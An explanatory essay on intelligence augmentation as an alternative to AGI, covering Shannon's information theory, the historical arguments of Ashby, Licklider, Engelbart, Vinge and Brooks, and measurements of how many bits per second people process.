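# Intelligence augmentation as an alternative to artificial general intelligence, and the limits on how fast people exchange information

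## What does it mean to augment intelligence instead of building AGI?

Intelligence augmentation (IA), also called intelligence amplification, means using tools, interfaces and networks to increase what people can do intellectually, while a person stays part of the thinking. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do about the full range of human intellectual work without a person involved. Both aims go back to the 1950s. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the founding meeting of AI research, wanted to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. That same year, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote about amplifying intelligence. *Participatory AI* (2025) traces work on augmentation from Ashby to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped to couple brains and computers tightly, and then to Douglas Engelbart,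 the engineer who invented the computer mouse.

Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach, understand and solve a complex problem. This definition doesn't specify whether the person must gain the ability or whether it can come from using a tool. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, raise the worry that a calculator helps its user multiply two long numbers correctly without improving the user's mathematical ability. On a strict reading, only a change in the person would count as augmentation. Most of the case for intelligence augmentation uses a broader reading that considers how well the person and the tool perform together.

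AGI is harder to define. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats it as a family of concepts, some much more demanding than others. One requires a machine that does most human professions as well as a typical person, while another requires a machine that matches the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted human psychometric tests to ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. These scores are now dated, but the uneven profile still matters for the definition because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, a psychometric standard requires parity across all the abilities. A system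 with one serious gap fails it, even if it does well on everything else.

Hendrycks and colleagues measure ability, but a system's ability doesn't determine whether a person takes part in the work. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can decide this by design. A very capable agent (software that plans and takes actions on its own) has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. The same model can therefore augment a person in one product and work alone in another.

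### Taking the person away

A usable test of whether a tool augments a person or automates the task is to remove the person, leave the tool running on the same task, and see how far performance falls. Feng and colleagues propose a similar procedure called assisted evaluation. The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent with no help. If it fails, a standby user may approve or reject its actions. If it fails again, the user may also give feedback and direction, and so on up to a user who runs the whole workflow. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level. They designed the procedure to certify agents, but it separates augmentation from automation just as well.

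A calculator needs a person to choose the sum and to notice if the answer is absurd. A search engine does somewhat more, since ranking a billion pages is a kind of selection, but a person still has to write the query, judge the results and combine them.

Whether a chatbot augments a person's intelligence depends on how they use it. A student who pastes in an essay question and hands in the reply contributes nothing after the first message, while one who drafts an argument, asks for objections and rewrites it keeps shaping the result. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes support for a person's own reasoning towards a solution from "end-to-end" support, where the person starts from a finished answer and reasons backwards, if at all.

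If an agent works unattended for hours and completes a task, it has automated that task. It isn't AGI unless it can do the same across roughly the full range of intellectual work.

Performance on the test can collapse because the agent lacks a permission, even if it doesn't need the expert's thinking. An agent that stops at a login screen, for example, needs a password that anyone could type. A fairer control replaces the expert with someone who supplies credentials and clicks "approve" on everything. If the results hold up, the expert was contributing only authority. The evaluator should also try reducing the opening request to one sentence, since a ten-page brief may contain most of the thinking. Removing the person sometimes improves the work because, as Feng and colleagues note, users may introduce errors into material too complex for them to follow.

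Augmentation is a matter of degree, and the degree depends on the task and the score that counts as success. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) discusses measures based on the ratio of machine to human cognitive work and observes that they fail when the machine does virtually everything, because there is no human left to augment.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Advocates of IA often fail to distinguish three claims: that augmentation could come before AGI, that it could make AGI unnecessary, and that it is safer or better to pursue than AGI. Someone can consistently accept any one of these and reject the other two.

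The claim about timing is that people with tools could reach superhuman ability before machines do so alone. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made it famous. Evidence for it would come from comparing unaided experts, experts with tools, and machines alone on the same tasks, with the date of each result recorded. The answer depends heavily on how "superhuman" and "AGI" are defined. People with pencil and paper already outperform people without them, so a low standard for "superhuman" makes the claim trivially true. Defining AGI by the ability of a "typical person" rather than a "best professional" could move its date by years.

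Whether augmentation could make AGI unnecessary depends on what people still add as machines improve. The evidence to look for is human-AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. A single such result at one date is weak evidence, and the trend matters more. Time and cost matter too, because a team that gives slightly better answers a hundred times more slowly will lose most of its customers. Even if augmentation met everyone's needs, companies might build AGI anyway. Augmented researchers might even build it sooner, in which case the timing claim would be true but the claim that augmentation makes AGI unnecessary would be false.

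The claim that augmentation is safer or better combines a prediction with a value judgment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) predicts that the more autonomous a system is, the more control people cede to it. Testing this would mean comparing how often and how badly equally capable systems fail with and without a person in the process, and checking how many errors the person catches. The prediction could be wrong. Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve actions without looking at them, and *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* warns that people who hand over their judgment, rather than routine work, risk losing the skills that make amplification effective. Augmentation also makes people with bad intentions more capable. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) states the value judgment as a principle that AI should enhance human capabilities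 and not replace or diminish them. Experiments can inform that principle but can't establish it. Someone might accept it while thinking the other two claims false, and would then have a reason for restraint but no reason to expect it.

### Bits, errors and delays

If a person is to stay part of the thinking, it matters how much they can take in and pass on. Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* starts from the same point, that a person affects the world only by what he can transmit "through his limited motor channels", based on what arrives through limited senses. The standard measure of such channels comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, who developed it for telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities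 holds. A choice among 32 equally likely symbols carries log2 32 = 5 bits, since five yes-or-no questions, each halving the set, always identify the symbol.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, an outcome of probability p carries −log2 p bits, so rare outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H = −Σ p log2 p

Shannon's example has four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. They carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively, so the average is 1.75 bits per letter, compared with 2 if all four were equally likely. The code 0, 10, 110, 111 achieves that average.

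Entropy counts all the variety in what a person does, including slips. To remove the slips, Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the paper that puts human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, use mutual information:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

Here A is the person's action and C is the context, meaning the task and everything leading up to this moment. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the context is known. It is zero when the person performs perfectly, because the context fully determines the correct action.

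Suppose a screen shows one of 32 equally likely symbols every second and a person presses the matching key. Without errors, H(A) = 5 bits, H(A|C) = 0, and the information rate is 5 bits per second. Now let the person press a wrong key 10% of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the 31 wrong keys. All 32 keys remain equally common, so H(A) is still 5 bits. But an observer who sees the screen can no longer be sure of the key:

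H(A|C) = −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 (0.1/31) ≈ 0.96 bits

The rate drops to about 4.04 bits per second. Simply deducting 10% would give 4.5, which is too generous. The same calculation at other error rates gives:

| Share of wrong keys | Bits/s after simply deducting errors | Actual information rate (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1% | 4.95 | 4.87 |
| 5% | 4.75 | 4.47 |
| 10% | 4.50 | 4.04 |
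| 20% | 4.00 | 3.29 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 1.52 |
| 31 in 32 (pure guessing) | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The extra loss arises because the receiver doesn't know which keystrokes are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second and corrupts 1% of them. It conveys 919 bits per second rather than 990. If the output were random, half the digits would still be right, but the line would convey no information. The rate also depends on the pattern of errors. If the person's 10% of slips always landed on the key immediately to the right (with the last key wrapping round to the first), the rate would be 4.53 bits per second, because each keystroke received would have only two possible intended keys.

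Channel capacity is the highest rate a channel can carry with arbitrarily few errors. *Information Theory and Cognition* (Sayood, 2018) defines it formally as the maximum mutual information over all input distributions. In the keyboard example, with errors spread evenly, using all symbols equally often already maximizes the mutual information, so 4.04 bits per second is also the capacity at that speed and error rate. Unlike a wire, a person can change speed. If the same person tried two symbols per second and got half of them wrong, the rate would fall to 2 × 1.52, or about 3 bits per second.

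Latency is the delay between a signal and the response to it, and it isn't determined by the rate at which information is sent. A courier who takes a day to deliver a ten-terabyte disk achieves nearly a gigabit per second, with a latency of one day. Someone pressing keys three seconds behind the screen can still convey 5 bits per second. That delay is fine for copying but too long for catching a falling glass. Raising the rate can also increase latency. Shannon noted that near-ideal coding generally requires a long delay at both ends, because the coder has to collect a long stretch of message before sending it efficiently.

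### What a bit count leaves out

Each of these numbers depends on the task as well as the movement. Zheng and Meister ask whether an observer should record a toe scratch in microns or in centimetres; the finer the measurement, the more distinct actions there are and the higher the entropy. The task determines which differences count. For a typist, pressing a different key is a different action, but pressing the same key after 92 milliseconds instead of 91 is not. If the 32-key task had also required four distinguishable, equally likely levels of force, each press would have carried 7 bits. And if one symbol came up half the time, with the other 31 sharing the rest equally, an error-free performance at the same speed would convey only 3.48 bits per second.

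Shannon's theory also assumes that the sender and receiver both know the possible signals beforehand, as Lappin and Bell (2021) stress in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*. This assumption suits a keyboard much better than a research meeting, where the most useful remark may be one that nobody anticipated.

A bit count also doesn't measure value or difficulty. Shannon set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and pointed out that a machine computing the digits of π produces zero entropy, because the sequence contains no element of chance. A mathematician who spends ten years on a conjecture and reports "true" conveys at most one bit. Someone reading out random digits conveys more than three bits per digit, though the digits may be worthless. In joint work with a machine, one well-judged "no" from a person can be worth more than an hour of typing, so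 a low information rate doesn't by itself show that the person contributes little.

In *The Bandwagon*, a one-page editorial, Shannon (1956) complained that information theory had become a fashion in biology, psychology, economics and other fields, and that its basic results pointed in a direction "not necessarily relevant" to them. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful there, but only through slow work with hypotheses and experiments. He wrote that if a human being acts like an ideal decoder in some situation, that is an experimental fact and not a mathematical one, and researchers must test it under many conditions. According to Sayood, a backlash soon stopped most work applying the theory to psychology, and it revived only in the last couple of decades, with firmer experimental support. Zheng and Meister, who cite the editorial, take their measurements from tasks with some criterion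 for a correct response, and they concede that an information rate would be hard even to define for dancing or dreaming.

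## Why did people expect augmentation to come first?

Most of the reasons for expecting augmentation to come first appeared in five texts published between 1956 and 1996. The texts start from different premises, and some defend only part of the claim.

### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, began with the limits of the brain. Intelligence tests had found few people with IQs above 150 and nobody above 200, so he saw little hope in waiting for a genius to solve the problems of a modern economy. He compared this to Roman engineers looking for stronger slaves when they needed a steam engine. A workman in the 1950s could control a thousand horsepower, while his own muscles supplied about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would give its user an IQ of a million. (The sum treats IQ as a quantity like horsepower. It is really a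 ranking against other people, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally.)

Ashby treated intelligence as the power of appropriate selection, so that is what such a device would amplify. Producing candidate answers is easy, because any random process does it. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols by his count, and if each symbol could be any of 50 signs, the equation is one of about 2^73 possible strings. He calculated that if the molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air were read as a binary code, the equation would appear more than 100,000 times a second. Every false equation of the same length would appear too. Children who learn mathematics become more selective, and write fewer equations because they leave out the false ones.

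Ashby argued that a machine can outdo its designer at selection, against the objection that it can select only what its designer built it to select. He replied that medieval engineers could have made the same objection about muscle power. A factory stoker spends a little energy moving coal into a furnace, and the coal releases much more, which turns the wheels. Selection can be amplified in the same way. Suppose someone who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and chooses Green, which is a one-bit selection. A secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

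In Ashby's design, a person states the conditions a solution must meet. His example was a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum family income above £500 a year. The machine keeps feeding random changes into the system until all the conditions hold. His small working example, the Homeostat, drew from about 300,000 random combinations of settings until four needles came to rest in the centre.

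Random search can be impractically slow. A problem with a thousand unknowns, each with a hundred possible values, has 100^1000 combinations. If the machine can settle each unknown separately, it needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. Whether the amplifier is practical therefore depends on how far a problem splits into independent parts. Ashby had reason to think that social and economic problems often split this way, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

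Ashby's argument shows that a narrow human input needn't limit the result, but it gives no reason to expect augmentation before AGI. Once the designer has built and connected the solver, the process runs automatically, and performance doesn't fall if the designer leaves. By the test of removing the person, the machine has therefore automated the problem-solving. According to an editor's introduction to a later reprint, AI programs very commonly use the process Ashby outlined.

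### Licklider's 85 per cent

Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, gave people a role for as long as their partnership with computers lasted. His evidence came from tracking his own activity in the spring and summer of 1957, during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, when he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the data because no two had measured the noise in the same way. He then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical labour was feasible.

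This is a sample of one, and Licklider hoped it wasn't typical. But if the figure held generally, a computer that did all the clerical work instantly would let a researcher do the same thinking in 15% of the time, or about 6.7 times as fast. If the computer did the clerical work ten times faster than a person, the researcher would be about 4.3 times as fast overall. No computer that only sped up clerical work could raise the gain above about 6.7 times, because the remaining 15% would still run at human speed.

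To get past that ceiling, the computer would have to help with the thinking itself. Licklider wanted people to work out problems by guided trial and error while the computer exposed flaws in their reasoning. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, judge the results and handle very unlikely situations. The computer would retrieve data, plot graphs, run simulations and test the hypotheses. He divided the work this way because people and computers have different strengths. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many parallel channels, while computers were fast and accurate but could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time.

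Licklider didn't expect the partnership between people and computers to last forever. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance until 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He argued that augmentation would come first because machines could take over routine work sooner than judgment, but he didn't think it would make AGI unnecessary.

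### Engelbart's compounding gains

Licklider mostly discussed what the computer should do. Engelbart thought the computer alone was too small a unit to improve. In his account, a person solves complex problems with four kinds of help: artefacts, language, methods and training. Artefacts are physical objects, including those for handling symbols. Language supplies the concepts a person uses to divide up the world. Methods organise the work, and training makes the person good at using the other three. Someone from a society without cars has the same eyes, hands and brain as a city driver, but can't drive through traffic without a lot of training.

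Since people can take only small mental steps, these aids break a large problem into manageable ones. A new artefact can change which steps are possible, which may call for new methods and concepts. Engelbart illustrated this with an architect at a three-foot screen. As the architect draws, the computer shows the excavation, stores his growing lists of specifications and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect can try a layout, see its consequences and change it while he still remembers why he wanted it.

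From this Engelbart concluded that a person's effectiveness was unlikely to be "intelligence limited". Dozens of disciplines could still improve the tools and methods people used, without changing the brain itself, and one improvement would trigger others. He advised researchers to pursue the quickest gains first and use their increased effectiveness to find the next ones. He wanted the first prototype to help computer programmers, presumably because more effective programmers could improve the prototype.

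That is a theory of compounding growth, and it gives augmentation a way to accelerate without any change to the brain. The acceleration depends on the size of each gain. Progress speeds up if every round makes researchers 10% more effective at producing the next, but it stalls if the easy improvements run out, or if the tool helps with typing when the difficulty lies elsewhere. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) argued about whether a group that keeps improving its own tools could get far ahead of everyone else, and one chapter takes Engelbart as a test case. His group built the system he described, called NLS, but had great trouble finding ways of working that made its users much better thinkers, and the group never got far ahead.

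### Vinge's easier road

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, turned the case for augmentation into a forecast about superhuman intelligence. He presented the essay at a NASA symposium and described four ways in which such intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might do so.
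- Interfaces might become so close that their users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might improve the human brain directly.

He expected at least one of these within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The first three depended largely on faster hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Once any of them happened, he thought, the new minds would build still better ones at ever shorter intervals, and humans would lose control of events, a point he called the Singularity.

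Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was "a much easier road" to superhuman minds than the AI projects most people imagined. People can already see, talk, plan and learn from a few examples, and AI researchers in 1993 couldn't build a machine that did all of this. As Vinge put it, "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved." He assumed that anyone building an AI would first have to work out what people really are and then construct machines that are "all of that", while anyone improving people could add to the abilities they already have.

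To get from better tools to superhuman ability, Vinge also had to assume that every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to pass it on, was an increase over natural intelligence. Companies were already making such improvements, often without recognising them as intelligence amplification, so progress wouldn't depend on anyone funding a large project. He suggested that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. That may well have been true, but top marks on a test designed for unaided people are far less than the runaway progress he forecast, and he gave no argument that the small increases would add up to it. He cited two precedents from biology, where new forms of life may have grown out of older ones or through cooperation between organisms, but he called this support "conjectural".

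Vinge did not want less money for AI research, since he expected AI and amplification to borrow from each other. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces was just as profound, and he listed projects that would look more important from that point of view. Computer science departments could start on these at once:

- **Problem-solving teams.** Designers would take problems normally left to machines, such as searching for the best point in a space with many dimensions, and build displays that let a person's intuition guide the search.
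- **Art.** People and graphics programs would merge their abilities, where existing tools mainly saved artists labour.
- **Chess.** Tournaments would admit teams of a human and a computer, which might encourage research on amplification as computer entrants had encouraged research on chess programs.
- **Mobile access.** People would use computers and networks without sitting in front of a machine.
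- **Decision support.** The user would guide the program as much as the program informed the user.
- **Group work.** Local networks would make a team more effective than its members, by keeping it focused and separating people's expertise from their egos.
- **The internet.** Its users and machines together would form a single tool.

Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the version he published in the *Whole Earth Review* later that year, omits that forecast.

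Other projects required biology. Researchers could build composite systems that relied on living tissue for functions nobody yet knew how to put into hardware. They could connect nerves to artificial limbs, or link computers directly to the brain, at rates that Vinge put anywhere from 100 to about a million bits per second. He also proposed giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were developing, since adding a fast connection to a finished brain looked far harder. The proposals to alter the brain are hard to reconcile with the claim that amplification is easy, because Vinge described some of their technical problems as close to intractable. Projects that leave the brain alone are easy to start, but it isn't obvious that they lead to superhuman minds, as altering the brain might.

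Vinge didn't think that amplification would stop anyone from building AI, either. He argued that every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. He had also hoped to find a clearly safer path, but ended up unsure that he had.

### Brooks's inequality

The computer scientist Fred Brooks summed up his thesis as "IA > AI" in a 1994 lecture, published as *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (Brooks, 1996). He argued, without forecasting a date, that at any given level of technology, a machine and a mind together can beat a machine that imitates a mind and works alone.

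Part of the expectation that augmentation would come first follows from simple logic. Suppose a machine alone scores M on some task, and a person working with the same machine can accept or change its answer. If the person always knows which answer is better, and deciding takes no time or effort, then the team's score T is at least M, because the person can always accept the machine's answer. If this holds at every date, the team reaches any fixed standard no later than the machine does. This is the most general form of the timing claim, and it doesn't require any theory of how brains work.

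But T ≥ M allows a tie, whereas Brooks claimed that the team would win. To win, the person must sometimes be right when the machine is wrong. The team can also lose if the person overrules correct answers or takes too long. Brooks's inequality is therefore a claim about people's judgment at a particular level of technology, and it can stop being true as machines improve, whatever he meant by "any given level".

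The record of AI up to 1994 gave Brooks good grounds for confidence in augmentation. Expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules, became extremely hard to maintain at about 2,500 to 3,000 rules. Speech and handwriting recognition still worked poorly after more than three decades of research. Developers who had once promised thinking machines were now offering a "pilot's assistant" or a "drilling advisor", which Brooks considered a healthy change. He wanted researchers to study how to connect mind and machine through "broad-band channels", using computer graphics to carry information into the mind and speech and pointing to carry it out. He also offered to bet that if a computer ever beat the world chess champion, the champion would win a rematch with the help of a suitable chess tool. IBM's Deep Blue won its match against the champion only three years after the lecture (Mind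 Matters, 2018).

### Is it easier to improve a brain than to build a mind?

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that starting from a working brain does not make it easier to create greater intelligence. Building a 747 from scratch is hard, but he asked whether it would be any easier to enlarge a living bird in stages until it was as big and fast as a 747, without killing it or causing it great discomfort. Each stage would have to work, and the engineer would still need to understand aerodynamics. Similarly, the brain may already contain evolved solutions to the hardest problems, but it has no documentation and no easy way to install upgrades.

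Yudkowsky also thought AI would probably come before augmentation, because part of the knowledge needed to upgrade a brain would be enough to build an AI. Raising an average person to the level of a very bright one is also a different achievement from raising a Nobel laureate beyond any human level.

A defender of augmentation can reply that the bird comparison fits implants and embryo experiments but hardly fits a workstation, because Engelbart's architect doesn't need surgery to use one. Similarly, people can fly as fast as a 747 by riding in one. This is a good reply, but it gives up much of the advantage Vinge saw in augmentation. If most of the new ability lies in the machine, someone still has to build it, and the human brain's existing solutions help much less with that.

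There is also an evolutionary objection to changing the brain itself. If a simple change made people more intelligent without any drawback, natural selection would probably have produced it already. This objection applies only to changes without drawbacks, though. Natural selection had to trade intelligence against the energy a brain burns and the size of head that can pass through a birth canal, and people today might happily accept a brain that needs more calories than their ancestors could get.

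tsvibt (2025) argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that people would have less motivation to make AGI if "millions of geniuses" were already curing cancer and ageing. This defence of human intelligence amplification requires many more people at the top of the existing human range, though nobody has to exceed that range. It is an argument that AGI would be unnecessary, and it gives little support to the claim that augmentation would come first. If the method worked on embryos, for example, the first geniuses would take about two decades to grow up.

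The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised different doubts in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he argued that brain-computer interfaces were an unlikely source of superintelligence. Surgery is risky, and healthy people can already get most of the benefits by looking at a screen and using their hands. More fundamentally, sending data into the brain faster wouldn't make a person think faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret it also improved. One brain also can't simply load a file from another, because each stores its concepts in its own way. Vinge had counted better access to information as added intelligence, but Bostrom denied that a closer connection makes its user more intelligent.

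Bostrom was more optimistic about networks and organisations. He thought that better ones might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but more probably they would gradually raise humanity's ability to solve problems, including the problem of building AI. On this view, the small increases are real but fall short of what Vinge expected from them.

Ashby and Engelbart offer the best answer to the point about interfaces, and neither relied on faster data entry. In the plumber example, a one-bit choice controls a 15.6-bit selection, and a faster connection between the two people would add nothing. A better notation or a well-organised display can also make a problem easier without making the person read faster. Defenders of augmentation have a weaker reply to Bostrom's view of networks. They can say that the increases need more time or investment, and that AI has had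 far more money. Brooks already complained in 1994 that AI had taken too large a share of public research funds and of the best minds. But Vinge had expected amplification to advance through ordinary commerce, without anyone needing to favour it.

### Which predictions came true?

The authors did best when they described equipment and worst when they judged how hard a piece of intelligence would be to automate.

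| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Licklider: networks of computer centres within 10 or 15 years | Right. The ARPANET, forerunner of the internet, linked its first sites in 1969. |
| Licklider: a 2,000-word speech recogniser after perhaps five years' work | Far too early. In 1994 Brooks still used speech recognition to show how far AI had to go. |
| Licklider: computers will not store the whole technical literature | Wrong. Storage became far cheaper than he expected. |
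| Licklider: a company president would use a computer interactively only as a hobby | Wrong. |
| Engelbart: the quickest gains will come from a personal display and new ways of working with it | Right about the display. The new ways of working came more slowly. |
| Vinge: computer access away from the desk | Right. Most people now carry it in a pocket. |
| Vinge: chess tournaments for human-computer teams | Organisers held them. |
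| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open, and dependent on the definition. |

*Intelligence is not Artificial* credits Engelbart's school with the graphical interface, the personal computer, the internet and assistants like Siri, and calls augmentation successful "beyond the hopes of its founding fathers". That is generous, since many other groups worked on the internet and Siri draws at least as much on AI. Still, hundreds of millions of people now work roughly as Engelbart's architect did.

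Ashby was right that a machine can select better than its designer. The editor of the reprint noted that a computer program had already beaten the world backgammon champion. Nobody has built Ashby's solver for unemployment and crime, partly because people disagree about the conditions it should meet. Licklider's interim has lasted much longer than 15 years, though it is still well within the 10 to 500 he allowed. He noticed that people instruct each other by stating goals but had to instruct computers by listing steps. He expected computers to accept goals eventually, and they now accept them in ordinary language.

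Vinge's central claim has fared badly. The largest advances in general ability since 1993 have come from machines, and no implant or interface has raised human ability by a comparable amount. He wrongly assumed that engineers would have to figure out what people are before they could build something similar. Instead, they trained neural networks on enormous quantities of human writing, images and code, and only partly understood the results. In a sense they followed his advice to build on problems that people had already solved, but they used the solutions to improve machines. Those machines became the most powerful tools for augmentation so far, so progress in augmentation now depends largely on progress in AI.

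## How many bits per second can a person act on?

When Licklider called people "narrow-band devices" in 1960, psychologists had already spent about a decade using Shannon's theory in the laboratory to try to measure how much information a person could turn into correct responses each second.

### Lamps and targets

In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick sat people in front of lamps that lit up in random order. Each lamp had its own key, and the person pressed the matching key as quickly as possible. Hick varied the number of lamps from two to ten. Reaction time went up with the number of lamps, but each extra lamp added less than the one before, and a logarithm fitted the results:

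reaction time = b log2(n + 1)

Here n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is the time a person needs for each bit. Hick added 1 to n because the person also has to tell whether any lamp has lit. At 0.2 seconds per bit, a choice between two lamps takes 0.32 seconds and a choice among ten takes 0.69 seconds, so a choice with five times as many options takes slightly more than twice as long.

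A year later the American psychologist Ray Hyman tested whether the delay came from the number of options or from the person's uncertainty about them. He made some lights come on more often than others, and made some likely to follow others, which lowers the entropy without removing any lights. Reaction time followed the entropy H:

reaction time = a + bH

Zheng and Meister review these experiments and put the rate at about 5 bits per second, though later designs gave rates from a few bits per second to ten. This rate is 1/b, the number of extra bits a person handles in each extra second. It leaves out a, the time needed to see a light and move a finger even when there is nothing to choose. If a were 0.2 seconds and b were 0.2 seconds per bit, a choice among eight lights (3 bits) would take 0.8 seconds, and the overall rate would be 3.75 bits per second.

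Paul Fitts, another American psychologist, applied the same idea to movement in 1954. In one of his tasks, people tapped a stylus back and forth between two metal plates as fast as they could without missing. In others they moved discs between pegs or pins between holes. Fitts varied the distance A between the centres of the targets and the width W of each target:

index of difficulty = log2(2A/W) bits

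movement time = a + b × index of difficulty

Moving between plates 1 inch wide and 8 inches apart has a difficulty of log2 16 = 4 bits. Halving the width or doubling the distance adds one bit, while doubling both the width and the distance leaves the difficulty unchanged. Practised people reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of 15 or 20 seconds, so a 4-bit movement took them 0.33 to 0.4 seconds.

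Fitts's laboratory figure is within roughly a factor of two of Hick's, but it measures a rate of aiming rather than a rate of choosing. Someone tapping back and forth between two plates always knows which comes next, so there is no choice to make and an observer could predict every tap. Fitts's formula measures how precisely the hand has to land, given how far it could have gone.

### The typist, the cube and the cards

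Zheng and Meister put these laboratory results alongside figures from typing, memory contests and video games. Their main example is an advanced typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 2 words per second:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The result depends heavily on the last factor. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits and the same typist would be working at nearly 48 bits per second. English is much more predictable, since the beginning of a word usually narrows down the rest. Typists rely on this and slow down sharply when copying random letters. In *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, The Transmitter's interview with both researchers, Meister says that 10 bits per second means the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, since 2^10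 is 1,024.

This typist is also unusually fast. According to The New York Times (2024), the typing data came from researchers in Finland who analysed 136 million keystrokes by 168,000 volunteers. The volunteers averaged 51 words per minute, or 4.25 bits per second by the same formula.

An obvious objection is that slow fingers hold the typist back. To separate taking information in from acting on it, Zheng and Meister turned to blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, and spent about 5.5 of those seconds on inspection. The cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements, or 2^65, so he took in 65 bits:

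65 bits / 5.5 s ≈ 11.8 bits/s

(The paper prints 10^16 arrangements, evidently an error, since that would be only 55 bits.) Turning the cube took the remaining 7.3 seconds, which comes to about 9 bits per second. Competitors tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning. If their hands were the bottleneck, turning should take much longer than looking.

Cherry had to remember the cube as well as see it, so the slow step might have been storage in short-term memory. Speed Cards gives a partial check. Contestants look through a shuffled deck of 52 cards for as long as they like, but can't begin to recall the order until five minutes after they first saw it. A deck has 52! possible orders, or about 2^226, and the record holder in 2018 needed 12.74 seconds:

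226 bits / 12.74 s ≈ 17.7 bits/s

Holding the information for minutes instead of seconds evidently didn't lower the rate. In another contest, Five Minute Binary, the record is 1,467 ones and zeros memorised in 300 seconds, or 4.9 bits per second. Memory athletes typically imagine walking through a familiar place and leaving the items along the route, so these figures describe trained people using an elaborate technique. The figures also reflect both perceiving and memorising, and Zheng and Meister admit that it's hard to see how anyone could measure perception without some period of memory.

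### From 5 to 50

The full list in Zheng and Meister's table, rearranged here from slowest to fastest, runs as follows:

| Activity | Duration | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a light | minutes | about 5 |
| Tetris (top-ranked players) | minutes | about 7 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 |
| StarCraft (professional player) | minutes | 10 |
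| Aimed movements | about 15 seconds | 10–12 |
| Blindfolded cube | 12.78 seconds | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | minutes | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | half a second | 30–50 |

The fastest entry is about ten times the slowest. The median, using the midpoint of each range, is about 11 bits per second, so 10 is a fair summary of the list but not an upper limit. The list also mixes world champions, expert workers and ordinary volunteers.

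Some entries in the table don't follow from their own inputs. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister assume that a player can put the T-shaped piece in 36 equally likely places and drops 3 to 4 pieces per second. That gives log2 36 ≈ 5.2 bits per piece and 15 to 21 bits per second, but the table lists 7. They intended the calculation as an upper bound, and good players do prefer some placements to others, but they don't explain the lower number. In StarCraft, a professional reaches 1,000 actions per minute at the height of a battle. At one bit per action, this is 16.7 bits per second, which matches the paper's text, but the table lists 10.

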